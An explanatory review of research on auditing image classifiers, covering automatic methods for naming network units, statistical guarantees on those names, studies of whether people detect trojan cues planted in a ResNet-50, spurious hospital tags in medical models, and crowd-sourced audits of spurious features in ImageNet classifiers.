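For $720, the researchers got two ratings of each of 90 photographs per name. They expected the correlations to be off by about 12% with SigLIP's priors and 16% with the fixed prior, so a true correlation of 0.20 would typically come out 0.02 or 0.03 too high or too low. These estimates come from a trial with five units that had clear names, such as "lizard". People would probably disagree more about ripples or a blurred background.

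### How five naming methods ranked

Oikarinen and colleagues used this procedure to compare five automatic naming methods on 100 units from each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

Linear Explanations names a unit with whichever concept on a fixed list best predicts the unit's activation across its whole range. CLIP-Dissect also picks from a list, using CLIP to find the best match. INVERT chooses the class label whose photographs the unit separates best from all others. Describe-and-Dissect, the method from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, has a language model summarize descriptions of the top images. MAIA is a language-model agent that can look at the top images, generate new ones and edit existing ones before naming the unit.

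The table gives the average correlations with the fixed prior and with SigLIP's priors:

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, fixed prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

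Linear Explanations came first in every column. The version in the study had used SigLIP to learn its names, which may have given it an advantage. But it also came first with the fixed prior, so SigLIP's influence on the ratings can't explain the whole lead. On the ResNet-50, though, the lead with the fixed prior was only 0.02, with standard errors of just over 0.01 on each score.

The researchers think Linear Explanations did best because it was the only method designed to explain all of a unit's activations. They suggest that the two methods based on language models did worse because those methods focus on the top images, which makes their names too specific, and because the quality of their names varies more. These methods used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, and newer models might do better. Non-expert raters may also favour simple names over specialized ones.

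Even the best scores are low. Linear Explanations averaged 0.19 over the four columns, while the invented "water" unit scored 0.26 with a precision of only 20%. The comparison is rough because real activations vary by degree, but it suggests that a typical one-word name leaves most of a unit's behaviour unexplained.

Descriptions score higher when they can include several concepts. Linear Explanations can describe a unit as a weighted sum, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". In an automatic test, where SigLIP replaced the human raters, the score of the version that learns from class labels rose from 0.18 to 0.29 on the ResNet-50, with an average of 4.4 concepts per unit, and from 0.27 to 0.32 on ViT-B/16, with about two. This is good evidence that many units respond to more than one thing, but longer descriptions are harder to understand, and people have to rate the photographs separately for each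 concept.

Another method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, divides a unit's activations into five ranges and names each one separately. It suits units whose weaker activations represent different concepts from their strongest ones, but it scored poorly in the same test. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that its list of concepts lacked the animal species and other specific terms needed to describe the units.

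### What a statistical guarantee covers

When a name scores well on one sample of photographs, part of the score may be luck, especially if the name was the best of a thousand candidates. Yan and colleagues calculate how large this effect can be. They describe naming as roughly the reverse of machine learning, because it involves searching for a label that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches human labels. The mathematics used to bound the error of a trained network can therefore also bound the error of a name.

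For several common scores, the margin of error is at most

r = √[ ln(2m/δ) / (2n) ]

where m is the number of candidate names, δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and n is the number of photographs that count. For precision, n is the number of photographs above the threshold. For recall, it is the number that show the named thing.

Suppose the annotator of the invented unit had chosen "water" from a list of 1,000 names, and we accept a 5% risk. With 2,000 photographs above the threshold, the margin on precision is 5 percentage points. With only the top 60, it is 30 points, so an observed precision of 90% guarantees a true precision of only 60% or more. If "water" had been the only candidate, the margin with those 60 photographs would be 18 points. For recall, the margin is 7 points with 1,000 photographs of water, but 33 points for a concept that appears in only 50 photographs.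 These margins cover the worst case, and actual errors will usually be smaller.

The name with the highest score in the sample therefore has a true score at most twice the margin below that of the best name on the list. But the best name on the list may still be a poor one, and more photographs won't help if the right name isn't there. The guarantee also takes the labels as given, so it doesn't cover mistakes by raters or by SigLIP. Finally, it applies only to images drawn at random from the same source as the sample, so a guarantee based on one hospital's X-rays doesn't extend to another's.

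The choice of score matters as much as the margin. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy settled fastest as the sample grew. Accuracy is the share of images on which the name and the unit agree, meaning that the name fits and the unit is active, or neither is true. For the invented unit at the lower threshold, "water" agrees with the unit on 47,800 of the 50,000 photographs, or 95.6%. A name that fits none of the photographs, such as "unicorn", agrees on 48,000, or 96%. Accuracy is therefore useless for choosing names, even when the estimate is precise.

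### A set of candidate names

Yan and colleagues also measure how much a name depends on the particular images in the dataset. They use the bootstrap, which simulates collecting new datasets by drawing images at random from the existing one. Each new dataset is as large as the original, but some images appear in it several times and others not at all. They run a naming method on 100 such datasets and count how often each name ranks first. They then collect names, starting with the most frequent, until the collected names cover the top-ranked name in at least 95 of the 100 runs.

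For CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection, the table shows the share of runs that produced the most frequent name and the average number of names needed to cover 90% of runs. Network Dissection is an older method that compares the image regions that activate a unit with outlines people drew around objects and other concepts.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect, top name | CLIP-Dissect, names needed | Network Dissection, top name | Network Dissection, names needed |
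|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 3.1 | 79% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51% | 5.9 | 91% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54% | 5.6 | 28% | 7.0 |

On ViT-B/16, CLIP-Dissect gave a unit its most frequent name only about half the time. The names also changed with the size of the dataset. With datasets of between 100 and 50,000 images, CLIP-Dissect named one unit "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", and another "sculpture", "reptiles" or "python".

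An auditor learns more from a set of names than from a single name. If the set contains "pond" and "lake", the uncertainty hardly matters. If it contains "water" and "metal", the unit may respond to both, and the audit report should not mention only water. The check also takes little extra computing time, because the images have to pass through the network only once. In one test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs increased the total computing time by about 30%.

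The researchers prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right name. The bound is higher when the set covers more of the runs and when a single run is less likely to pick the wrong name. They assume that the right name is on the list and that it beats every other name by a clear margin. A unit that responds equally to water and metal has no such name, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the units for which a set would be most useful. They also treat the runs as independent, although all of them draw on the same images.

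For the same reason, the bootstrap can't show what would happen with photographs from elsewhere. If water always appears with reeds in the original dataset, it will do so in all 100 copies. To test this, an auditor needs photographs from another source, including some of water without reeds and some of reeds without water.

A stable name can also be wrong. Network Dissection gave very stable names on ViT-B/16, but in the automatic test by Oikarinen and colleagues, names from a version of it had an average correlation of only 0.03 with units in the same type of network. The two studies looked at different parts of the network, and both had to adapt a method that was not designed for transformers.

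### Whether names written by models escape the problem

A program can examine far more images than a person can, but most automatic methods still start from the images that activate a unit most. Three papers from 2026 try to correct for this by testing names on new images or by looking for images that should activate the unit but don't.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests each name on images that a text-to-image model generates from it. The method, SIEVE, first excludes units whose strongest activations are not much higher than their typical ones. For each remaining unit, it crops the top 20 images to the region that activates the unit most. It then sorts the crops into groups, so that a unit can have several meanings, and gives each group two names from a list. Finally, it measures the share of each name's generated images that activate the unit more strongly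 than 99% of the original photographs do.

One unit in a ResNet-18 shows why the test is useful. Its top images suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Of the images generated for "curly dense coat", 98% strongly activated the unit, compared with 26% for "small round beards".

For a ResNet-50, SIEVE's names averaged 86.3% on this test and CLIP-Dissect's averaged 57.9%. However, SIEVE discards names that score below average and then recalculates the average. If five names score 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, their average is 60%, but discarding the two lowest raises it to 80% without improving any name. Without this step, SIEVE scored 72.9%, which is still well above CLIP-Dissect and is the better guide to the quality of the names SIEVE proposes. Discarding bad names is useful in an audit, but the auditor should report how many units lost their names.

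The score measures recall on generated images and ignores precision, so a name that is too narrow can still score well. If a unit responds to all dogs, nearly every generated picture of a poodle will activate it, and "poodle" will pass. The test also depends on the image generator. On a network trained on satellite photographs, which look quite different from the generated images, SIEVE's score fell to 75.5%.

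*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images to search for better names as well as to test them. A language model receives a list of names with their scores and proposes a new one. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the new name's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the best names. For one unit, the search began with names such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the units ended up with a name that was not on the initial list.

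LINE scored highest of four methods on a benchmark that also uses generated images. The benchmark measures how often a generated image of the named thing activates the unit more strongly than a random photograph does. LINE averaged 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. On real photographs, the correlation between the units' activations and SigLIP's estimates of whether the photographs show the named thing averaged only about 0.05 for LINE. This was still the highest average, but Describe-and-Dissect was close behind at 0.04 and did better than LINE on both networks trained on scenes.

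Such correlations are comparable only within one study. For the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.19 in the automatic test by Oikarinen and colleagues and 0.03 in this one. A name can also do well on generated images and still predict little about real photographs. If a unit responds to both water and metal, generated pictures of water will nearly always activate it more than a random photograph does, even if most of the photographs that activate it show metal. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that when a unit has several meanings, LINE may follow only one.

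LINE also has an advantage on this benchmark because it uses the same image generator that the benchmark does. With a different generator, LINE's score fell but stayed above the other methods' scores.

Some names were also tested by editing real photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train from a scene reduced the activation of the unit named after it to almost nothing. These edits are stronger evidence of what activates a unit than generated pictures are, but the editing program sometimes left the object in place or added flaws.

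In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) take each of the 30 images that activate a unit most and find the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below average. If the top images show cats in cartons, and similar pictures of cats without cartons leave the unit inactive, "carton" is a better name than "cat".

The method represents each image as a list of numbers from CLIP and subtracts what the two images have in common:

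v = φ(x⁺) − γ · ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ · φ(x⁻)

φ(x⁺) represents the image that activates the unit, φ(x⁻) represents the paired image that does not, and the angle brackets measure how similar they are. The constant γ sets how much of the shared content to remove. The method averages the results over all pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and selects the name that best fits the average. For one unit, other methods produced "spider" or "garden spider", while this one produced "spider web". One of the top five images showed a web with no spider, which supports "spider web".

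Subtracting too much can make the method choose the wrong name. For a unit whose top images showed elephants, the inactive partners showed other animals in similar places. The method removed what the animals had in common and chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ at 0.5 instead of 1, it chose "African elephant". The problem was worse for photographs of skin lesions, where the active and inactive images looked so alike that full subtraction removed much of the useful information.

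On generated images, the contrastive method's names activated the units more strongly than names from the three other methods. On real photographs, Linear Explanations still scored higher than the contrastive method, with an average correlation of 27.6% compared with 24.2%, again using SigLIP as the judge. Bouanani and colleagues note that Linear Explanations learns from the full range of activations, and the correlation is computed over that same range. Contrastive images seem most useful for finding which part of the top photographs matters, while fitting a name to the full range seems most useful for finding how broadly the name applies.

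Names written by models therefore have the same problem. The new methods produce names that work better on generated images, but the gains were smaller or disappeared where the researchers also checked real photographs. All these scores compare programs with other programs, so an auditor can't use them to judge whether a program names units better than a person would.

Automatic scoring also needs to be checked. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of text models, Chen found that a rule that didn't use the explanations scored 0.979 on reconstructed test items, while language models that did use them scored 0.838. For a vision model, an auditor can swap the names of different units and score them again. If the scores barely fall, the test isn't measuring whether the names fit the units.

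## Whether people find shortcuts planted in a model

A name that passes tests on new images describes what activates a unit, but an auditor wants to know what the model relies on for its predictions. Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts an ordinary classifier uses, so an auditor can't tell how many they missed. Researchers have therefore trained models to rely on shortcuts the researchers chose, so that they can count how often people find them.

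Planted cues let researchers measure two rates. The hit rate is the share of planted cues that the auditor reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a cue in which the auditor reports one. If an auditor with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30% examines 100 classes, ten of which depend on a shortcut, the auditor will report eight real shortcuts and 27 that don't exist. Fewer than a quarter of the reports will be right.

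### Twelve cues in one network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 cues in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They altered a small share of the training images or their labels and trained the network for two more passes through the data. Each cue then led the network to give one particular wrong answer. Such cues are called trojans, and there were three kinds:

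- Four were patches, such as a smiley or a clownfish, pasted onto a photograph.
- Four were styles, such as elephant skin or wood grain, which change the look of the whole photograph.
- Four were natural objects that already appeared in some photographs. The researchers changed only the labels, so that a photograph containing a fork, for example, counted as a "cicada".

On new images, the patches produced the intended wrong answer 92% to 98% of the time and the styles 82% to 100%. The natural objects did so only 31% to 43% of the time. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a routine accuracy test would have shown little sign of the shortcuts.

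The researchers then used nine tools to make pictures of what leads the network to each wrong answer. Four were versions of feature visualization. They differed in whether they showed the output unit for the wrong class or ten hidden units that contribute to it, and in how they built the image. The Fourier version, which Olah and colleagues used, builds the image from waves and adjusts the waves. The CPPN version uses a small second network to generate the image and adjusts that network.

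The other five tools look for something that changes the network's answer when added to a photograph. TABOR, which comes from computer security, searches for a small pattern that does this. The second tool creates an adversarial patch, a synthetic image that produces the wrong answer wherever it is pasted. Two more make such patches with an image generator, one by adjusting the generator's internal activations and the other by retraining it. The last, SNAFUE, looks for pieces of real photographs that the network processes much as it processes the synthetic patches.

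### How often people chose the right cue

For each cue, participants saw ten pictures from one tool and chose which of eight options the pictures most resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options had similar colours or meanings to the right one. The study had 1,000 participants, 100 for each of the nine tools and another 100 who saw the pictures from all nine together.

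The table shows the share of correct answers. The averages for each kind of cue are calculated from the published scores for single cues.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualization, hidden units, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualization, output unit, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualization, hidden units, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
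| Feature visualization, output unit, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Generator patches, adjusted activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Generator patches, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

People identified the cues at most half the time, whether they used one tool or all nine together. With Fourier feature visualizations, they did no better than guessing, partly because the particular images were poor. Casper and colleagues used ready-made software, and some runs produced only a grey square. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the usual settings transfer poorly from GoogLeNet to other networks, so more careful tuning might have helped.

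Feature visualization did reveal some of the planted shortcuts. With CPPN images of the output unit, 97% of participants recognized the smiley and 83% the fork, but only 4% recognized the donut and 1% the strawberry. An auditor who tested the tool only on the smiley would greatly overestimate how well it works.

Images of hidden units, which are what an annotator usually names, helped less than images of the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes a cue through several units together, and that looking at many units introduces distractions. Their method of choosing units may also have contributed. They doubled each unit's activation on ordinary validation photographs and kept the ten units that most raised the score for the wrong class. A unit that responds only to a smiley patch would be almost inactive on those photographs, so doubling its activation would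 change little and the unit would not be chosen. This should be less of a problem with natural shortcuts, because those cues appear in ordinary photographs, as ponds do in photographs of drakes.

Showing all the pictures together gave the highest average, but its lead over the best single tool (49% against 47%) was not statistically significant. For each of the 12 cues, at least one tool did better alone than all nine together. For the donut, one tool reached 86%, while the full set reached 45%. Unhelpful pictures apparently distracted people from helpful ones. An auditor can't simply choose the best tool, because the best one differs from cue to cue. The two generator methods are closely related, yet 98% of people identified the fork with one and 1% with the other.

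### What the multiple-choice score can hide

Some of the correct answers were probably accidents. TABOR's pictures look like random noise, yet 45% of participants who saw them correctly chose the jellybean style. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the jellybeans more than the other options. Pictures can also lead people to wrong answers, as they must when only 1% of people choose the fork, far fewer than would by guessing.

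The 12.5% chance level is therefore a poor baseline for any single cue. A better one would be the answers people give when they see pictures made from the same network before anyone planted the cues. If 40% of people already chose jellybeans for those pictures, a score of 45% after planting would mean very little.

The study also provides no false-alarm rate, because every question had a right answer and participants could not say that the pictures showed nothing. People who can pick the fork from eight options may still report a fork in a network that ignores forks.

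The researchers gave CLIP the same questions to see whether a program could replace the participants. Its average confidence in the right answer was 6% to 21%, depending on the tool. People did better than CLIP with seven of the nine tools, and the gap was largest for the tools that helped people most. With the best single tool, people scored 47% and CLIP 6%. The two measures differ slightly, since one counts people and the other averages a model's confidence. The result suggests that CLIP alone isn't a reliable judge of whether pictures reveal a shortcut, but it doesn't show how newer models would do.

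Casper and colleagues also tested 16 heatmap tools, which mark the parts of a photograph that influenced the network's answer. They measured how closely each tool's heatmap matched the position of a patch planted in the photograph, so the test involved no participants and no feature visualization. Most tools struggled to beat a simple program that traces edges in the picture. Only occlusion, which moves a covering patch across the photograph, beat it consistently. That supports using patches to locate what activates a unit, although the researchers note that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several.

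### The follow-up competition

Casper and colleagues then invited other teams to beat the 49% score and to identify four more natural-object cues, which they had kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four teams' new ways of producing pictures or captions for the original 12 cues. The organizers again surveyed 100 people for each method. Yun and colleagues set a new record with a refined version of the retrained-generator method, though the report gives the scores only in a chart. The report still describes helping people to find such cues reliably as difficult, and style cues remained the main obstacle.

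The secret cues were a harder test in one way, because the teams had no list of options to choose from. The teams could use any method but had only one guess per cue, according to the organizers' competition page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, retrained generator | Right | Right | Right | Right |
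| Nicolson, TextCAVs | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Moore and colleagues, FEUD | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Tagade and Rumbelow, Prototype Generation | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Nguyen, SNAFUE | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, which is much better than the earlier scores would suggest. But the guesses came from specialists who had months to work on the problem and knew that there were four cues, each a natural object.

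Both teams that found all four cues also compared the altered network with a normal one, which an auditor may not have. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, estimates how sensitive a network is to a concept described in words. Its automatic version ranks concepts by how much more sensitive the altered network is to them than an ordinary ImageNet network is. If "carrot" raises the score for "drum" in the altered network but not in the ordinary one, carrots are an obvious candidate for the planted shortcut. This comparison would probably miss a shortcut that comes from the dataset itself, because the ordinary network would have learned it too.

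Prototype Generation is the entry closest to ordinary feature visualization. It makes an image to activate a class's output unit, with few constraints on the image. Tagade and Rumbelow found three of the four secret cues with it, but report that raising the unit's activation tended to bring out the class's normal features and obscure subtler ones, including planted cues. This tendency remained after they changed the search objective. Similarly, a synthetic image of "drake" might show a green head and leave out the pond, even if the pond affects many predictions.

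### Medical images with a hospital tag

Casper and colleagues measured how often people identified a planted cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also examined models with no planted cue, so their work is relevant to false alarms. They tested heatmaps, concept activation (which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user supplies), and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. None of their results concern feature visualization or names for units.

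The models estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or recognized ten breeds of dog. The planted cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, the researchers added the tag only to hand X-rays from the pre-puberty group, so a model could learn to predict "pre-puberty" whenever the tag appeared.

To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they calculated a score:

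score = P[ f(x + s) = j | f(x) ≠ j ]

Here f(x) is the model's answer for image x, s is the cue, and j is the class that goes with it. The score is the probability that adding the cue changes an answer other than j to j. If the tag changes 180 out of 200 such answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class.

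They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. The similarity is 1 if the two are identical, and the researchers treated values above 0.75 as high. A useful method should score high when the model relies on the tag and low when the model ignores it.

| Heatmap method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
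|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With dogs, the heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as clearly when the model did not rely on it as when it did. The simplest method even highlighted the tag more clearly when the model did not rely on it. An auditor who took a highlighted tag as proof of a shortcut would therefore raise many false alarms. With the blurred background, the heatmaps matched the ideal poorly (0.13 to 0.35) even when the model relied on the blur.

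Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only other concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, they found no significant difference between normal and spurious models. An auditor who tested only anatomical concepts would have had no reason to suspect the tag.

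Ranking training images by influence could also reveal a cue if the auditor started from an image containing it. For a tagged X-ray, a larger share of the most influential training images had tags when the model relied on tags. However, a common check on such rankings, the share of top images in the same class as the test image, improved in the spurious models, so the explanation looked more trustworthy when the model was worse.

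### What participants made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and did not tell the other. The table gives the median ratings.

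| Explanation | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, spurious model | Warned, normal model | Warned, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people did not clearly reject the spurious models with any of the methods. When warned, they clearly rejected them only if they saw concept activation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective for finding unknown cues.

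Even without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept activation gave the spurious model a median rating one point lower than the normal one. With concept activation, the warning lowered both medians by a point, so it may have made people more suspicious in general without making them better at telling the two models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, but this possibility is a reason to include some normal models whenever researchers test auditors.

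### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a cue

To confirm a suspected shortcut, an auditor can change the cue and see whether the model's answers change. Adebayo and colleagues checked their own models with a score that works this way, which doesn't require anyone to interpret a picture. An auditor who suspects water can edit a pond into photographs of other birds and count how many the model then labels "drake". Editing the photographs could itself change the answers, so it helps to add something else, such as a lawn, for comparison.

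Discovering a cue is harder because someone has to think of it first. A heatmap can't highlight a tag in an X-ray that has none, and concept activation can't test a concept that nobody supplies. In the "unknown" condition tested by Adebayo and colleagues, the user sees explanations only for ordinary images without the cue. This partly accounts for the failure, but an engineer who receives a finished model and a clean set of test images could realistically face the same situation.

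Naming units from photographs could avoid part of this problem. If a unit responds to hospital tags and the auditor sorts the training images by its activation, tagged X-rays should rank highest even if nobody suspected the tag. This works only if the images include the tag, the auditor picks that unit, and the annotator notices the tag instead of writing "child's hand". Neither Casper and colleagues nor Adebayo and colleagues tested this procedure, so their results don't show how often it succeeds.

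The multiple-choice task falls between confirming a known cue and discovering an unknown one. Participants did not know the cue beforehand, but it was always among the eight options. Someone who picked "fork" might have written "metal bars" without the list. The scores therefore probably overestimate how often people would find a cue unaided from the same pictures. Audits for unknown shortcuts depend on discovery, so a low number of reported shortcuts may only mean that annotators missed the rest.

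### How far planted cues resemble natural shortcuts

Casper and colleagues caution that planting a cue tends to create a very strong link between the cue and the answer, so finding a planted cue may be much easier than finding a real fault. They also chose objects that most people would recognize. In their competition report, they call the test a basic sanity check.

How easily a cue can appear as a recognizable object in a picture seems to matter more to whether people find it than how strongly it affects the network. The natural objects had the weakest effect on the network, but with the best tools people identified them about 80% of the time. The styles had a much stronger effect, but people's success at identifying them remained close to chance. In the competition, four of the five teams found the chair, even though it produced the wrong answer in only 18% of cases. The comparison is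 imperfect because participants chose among words for the natural objects and among pictures for the other cues.

Adebayo and colleagues had similar difficulty with the blurred background, although they used different tools and measures. Cues that affect much of an image without forming an object therefore deserve particular caution. Many natural shortcuts could be like this, such as soft lighting, a camera's colour balance or the texture of open water. If an audit finds people, tools and animals but no such cues, the method may be unable to reveal them.

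Some natural shortcuts are also hard to put into words because several things occur together. Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to find out what makes a network mistake one breed of dog, the redbone, for another, the vizsla. The pictures it returned looked alike, but several of them shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, so the researchers could not tell by looking which of these mattered. The cause may be a combination that no short name describes, unlike a planted fork, for which there is one right answer.

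A planted cue also looks out of place. An annotator will immediately notice a fork in a picture for "cicada", because forks have nothing to do with cicadas, but may not think to mention water in a picture for "drake", where it looks normal. Some of the best tools could even miss the water. Yun and colleagues and Moore and colleagues both steered their searches away from anything that resembled the target class, to avoid recovering its usual features. If a network has learned to use ponds to recognize drakes, such a search might avoid ponds too.

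Natural shortcuts should be easier to find in one respect. The benchmark assumes that the auditor has no images containing the cue, so it tests synthetic pictures rather than a unit's natural exemplars. A cue learned from ordinary training data must appear in that data, so an auditor with access to the data can look at real examples. The low scores are good evidence that people often fail to recognize a cue from synthetic images, but they don't show how well people would do with photographs that contain it.

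## What human-annotated audits of ImageNet classifiers establish

In the largest audits of ImageNet classifiers, people looked at photographs containing cues that a network had learned from ordinary training data. In Singla and Feizi's study and its extension, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, crowd workers judged 5,000 pairs of a class and a unit. Nobody planted these cues, so no one can calculate a hit rate for the workers, but researchers tested whether the accuracy of several classifiers depends on the cues the workers found.

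### From 2,048 units to five per class

Singla and Feizi annotated an adversarially robust ResNet-50 because earlier research had found that units in robust networks often respond to things people can recognize. From the 2,048 units in the last layer before the output, they kept the five for each class that add most to the class score on average.

This ranking can pick units that don't affect which class wins. For example, a unit may rank high because it adds 2 points to the score for "drake" on a typical photograph of a drake, even though it also adds 2 points to the score for every other class.

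By design, the ranking does not depend on whether the network's answers are right. An earlier method, Barlow, looked for units linked to a network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi point out that a network may classify every image of a class correctly because of a spurious feature, which would leave no mistakes to analyze.

Workers saw five photographs for each unit, their heatmaps, and altered copies called feature attacks. A computer makes these copies by changing a photograph over 25 steps to raise the unit's activation, with a limit on the total change. In the example of the cougar and the wires, the heatmap didn't settle the question, but the altered copy exaggerates the wires.

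This design addresses part of the criticism of synthetic images, because workers always had the photographs as well. Workers seem to have based most of their answers on the heatmaps. In their written reasons, they used "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times, and "amplified", which referred to the feature attacks, only 29 times. However, their instructions were to ignore the amplified images unless the red region covered several objects, so the count doesn't show how useful those images could have been.

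### Five votes per pair

Workers saw the pictures of the unit alongside the name and definition of the class, a broader category, links to Wikipedia and three ordinary photographs of the object. They chose between main object, separate object and background, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers promised a bonus for detailed written reasons and rejected short, generic ones.

The first audit had 205 workers and the extension had 137. Workers earned 10 cents per judgement and about $8 an hour on average, which implies about 45 seconds per judgement. The 25,000 judgements in the two audits therefore cost about $2,500 before bonuses and fees.

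Five workers judged each pair. If at least three chose "separate object" or "background", the unit counted as spurious for that class, and otherwise it counted as core. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, show the votes on one unit for the Alpine ibex, a wild goat:

| Answer | Confidence | What the worker said the focus was on |
|---|---|---|
| Main object | 4 | The ibex's leg and head |
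| Main object | 3 | The ibex |
| Background | 3 | The background |
| Background | 5 | A mountain |
| Separate object | 5 | A mountain |

The unit counted as spurious by three votes to two. If one of the three had voted the other way, it would have counted as core. This pair counts the same in the totals as one on which all five workers agreed.

Voting removes many individual mistakes, but when spurious features are rare, the remaining mistakes make up a larger share of the spurious labels. Suppose workers make mistakes independently and each is wrong 13% of the time, the rate Oikarinen and colleagues found for a different task. A majority of five would then be wrong only 1.8% of the time. But because most pairs are core, about 80 of the 630 pairs labelled spurious, or one in eight, would really be core. Shared misunderstandings would make this worse. The average worker in the extension judged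 140 pairs, so one person's misreading of the question could affect many votes.

The confidence ratings can't show whether workers were overconfident, because nobody knows the right answers. But the researchers published the individual responses, so anyone can check whether votes made with high confidence agree with the majority more often than those made with low confidence. An auditor could also treat three-to-two votes as undecided and ask more people.

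### Judging a location instead of giving a name

Deciding whether a feature lies on the object is easier than naming it, and the decision can be right when a name would be wrong. For one unit for the ruffed grouse, a game bird, all five workers said the feature was on the main object. In their reasons, they mentioned feathers, a wing and the bird as a whole. People would expect different photographs from each of these names, but all three support the same vote. Similarly, workers could call a unit for drakes "water", "ripples" or "reeds" and still agree that the feature is outside the bird.

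The vote is less reliable when the cue touches the object. The workers who judged the ibex disagreed about whether the unit responds to the animal or to the mountain behind it, and the verdict depends on which it is. Fingers holding a plaster, another cue in the audit, are probably easier to confuse with the object than a distant sky is.

Some features have no clear location. Singla and Feizi warn that heatmaps and feature attacks may not reveal cues such as gender or race, so their approach may miss them.

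A verdict of core or spurious also applies to only one class. An auditor can keep the name "mountain" from one class to another for a unit that probably responds to mountains, but that unit was spurious for the Alpine ibex, the marmot and the ski, and core for the valley and the volcano. Wang and colleagues report that 63.8% of the spurious features were core for some other class.

The main disadvantage of the vote is that it doesn't identify what an auditor should test. To check whether ponds make a classifier predict "drake", someone has to know that the unit may respond to ponds. Wang and colleagues suggest that a program could replace the workers by outlining the object and measuring how much of the heatmap lies outside it. Such a program would not need to identify what the heatmap highlights.

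Workers did name features in a project by Wong and colleagues (2021). According to Singla and Feizi, those workers had to identify what several images had in common without any highlighting, which is difficult when the images share more than one thing.

The statement "The model uses water as a shortcut for drakes" contains four claims, and the vote bears most directly on the last, that the feature is spurious for the class. The heatmap gives some evidence of what drives the unit. The vote doesn't test whether a name is accurate or show whether the prediction depends on the unit.

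### How many spurious features the workers found

In the first audit, workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs (14%) to be spurious. At least one of the five units was spurious in 93 of the 232 classes. In three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five were.

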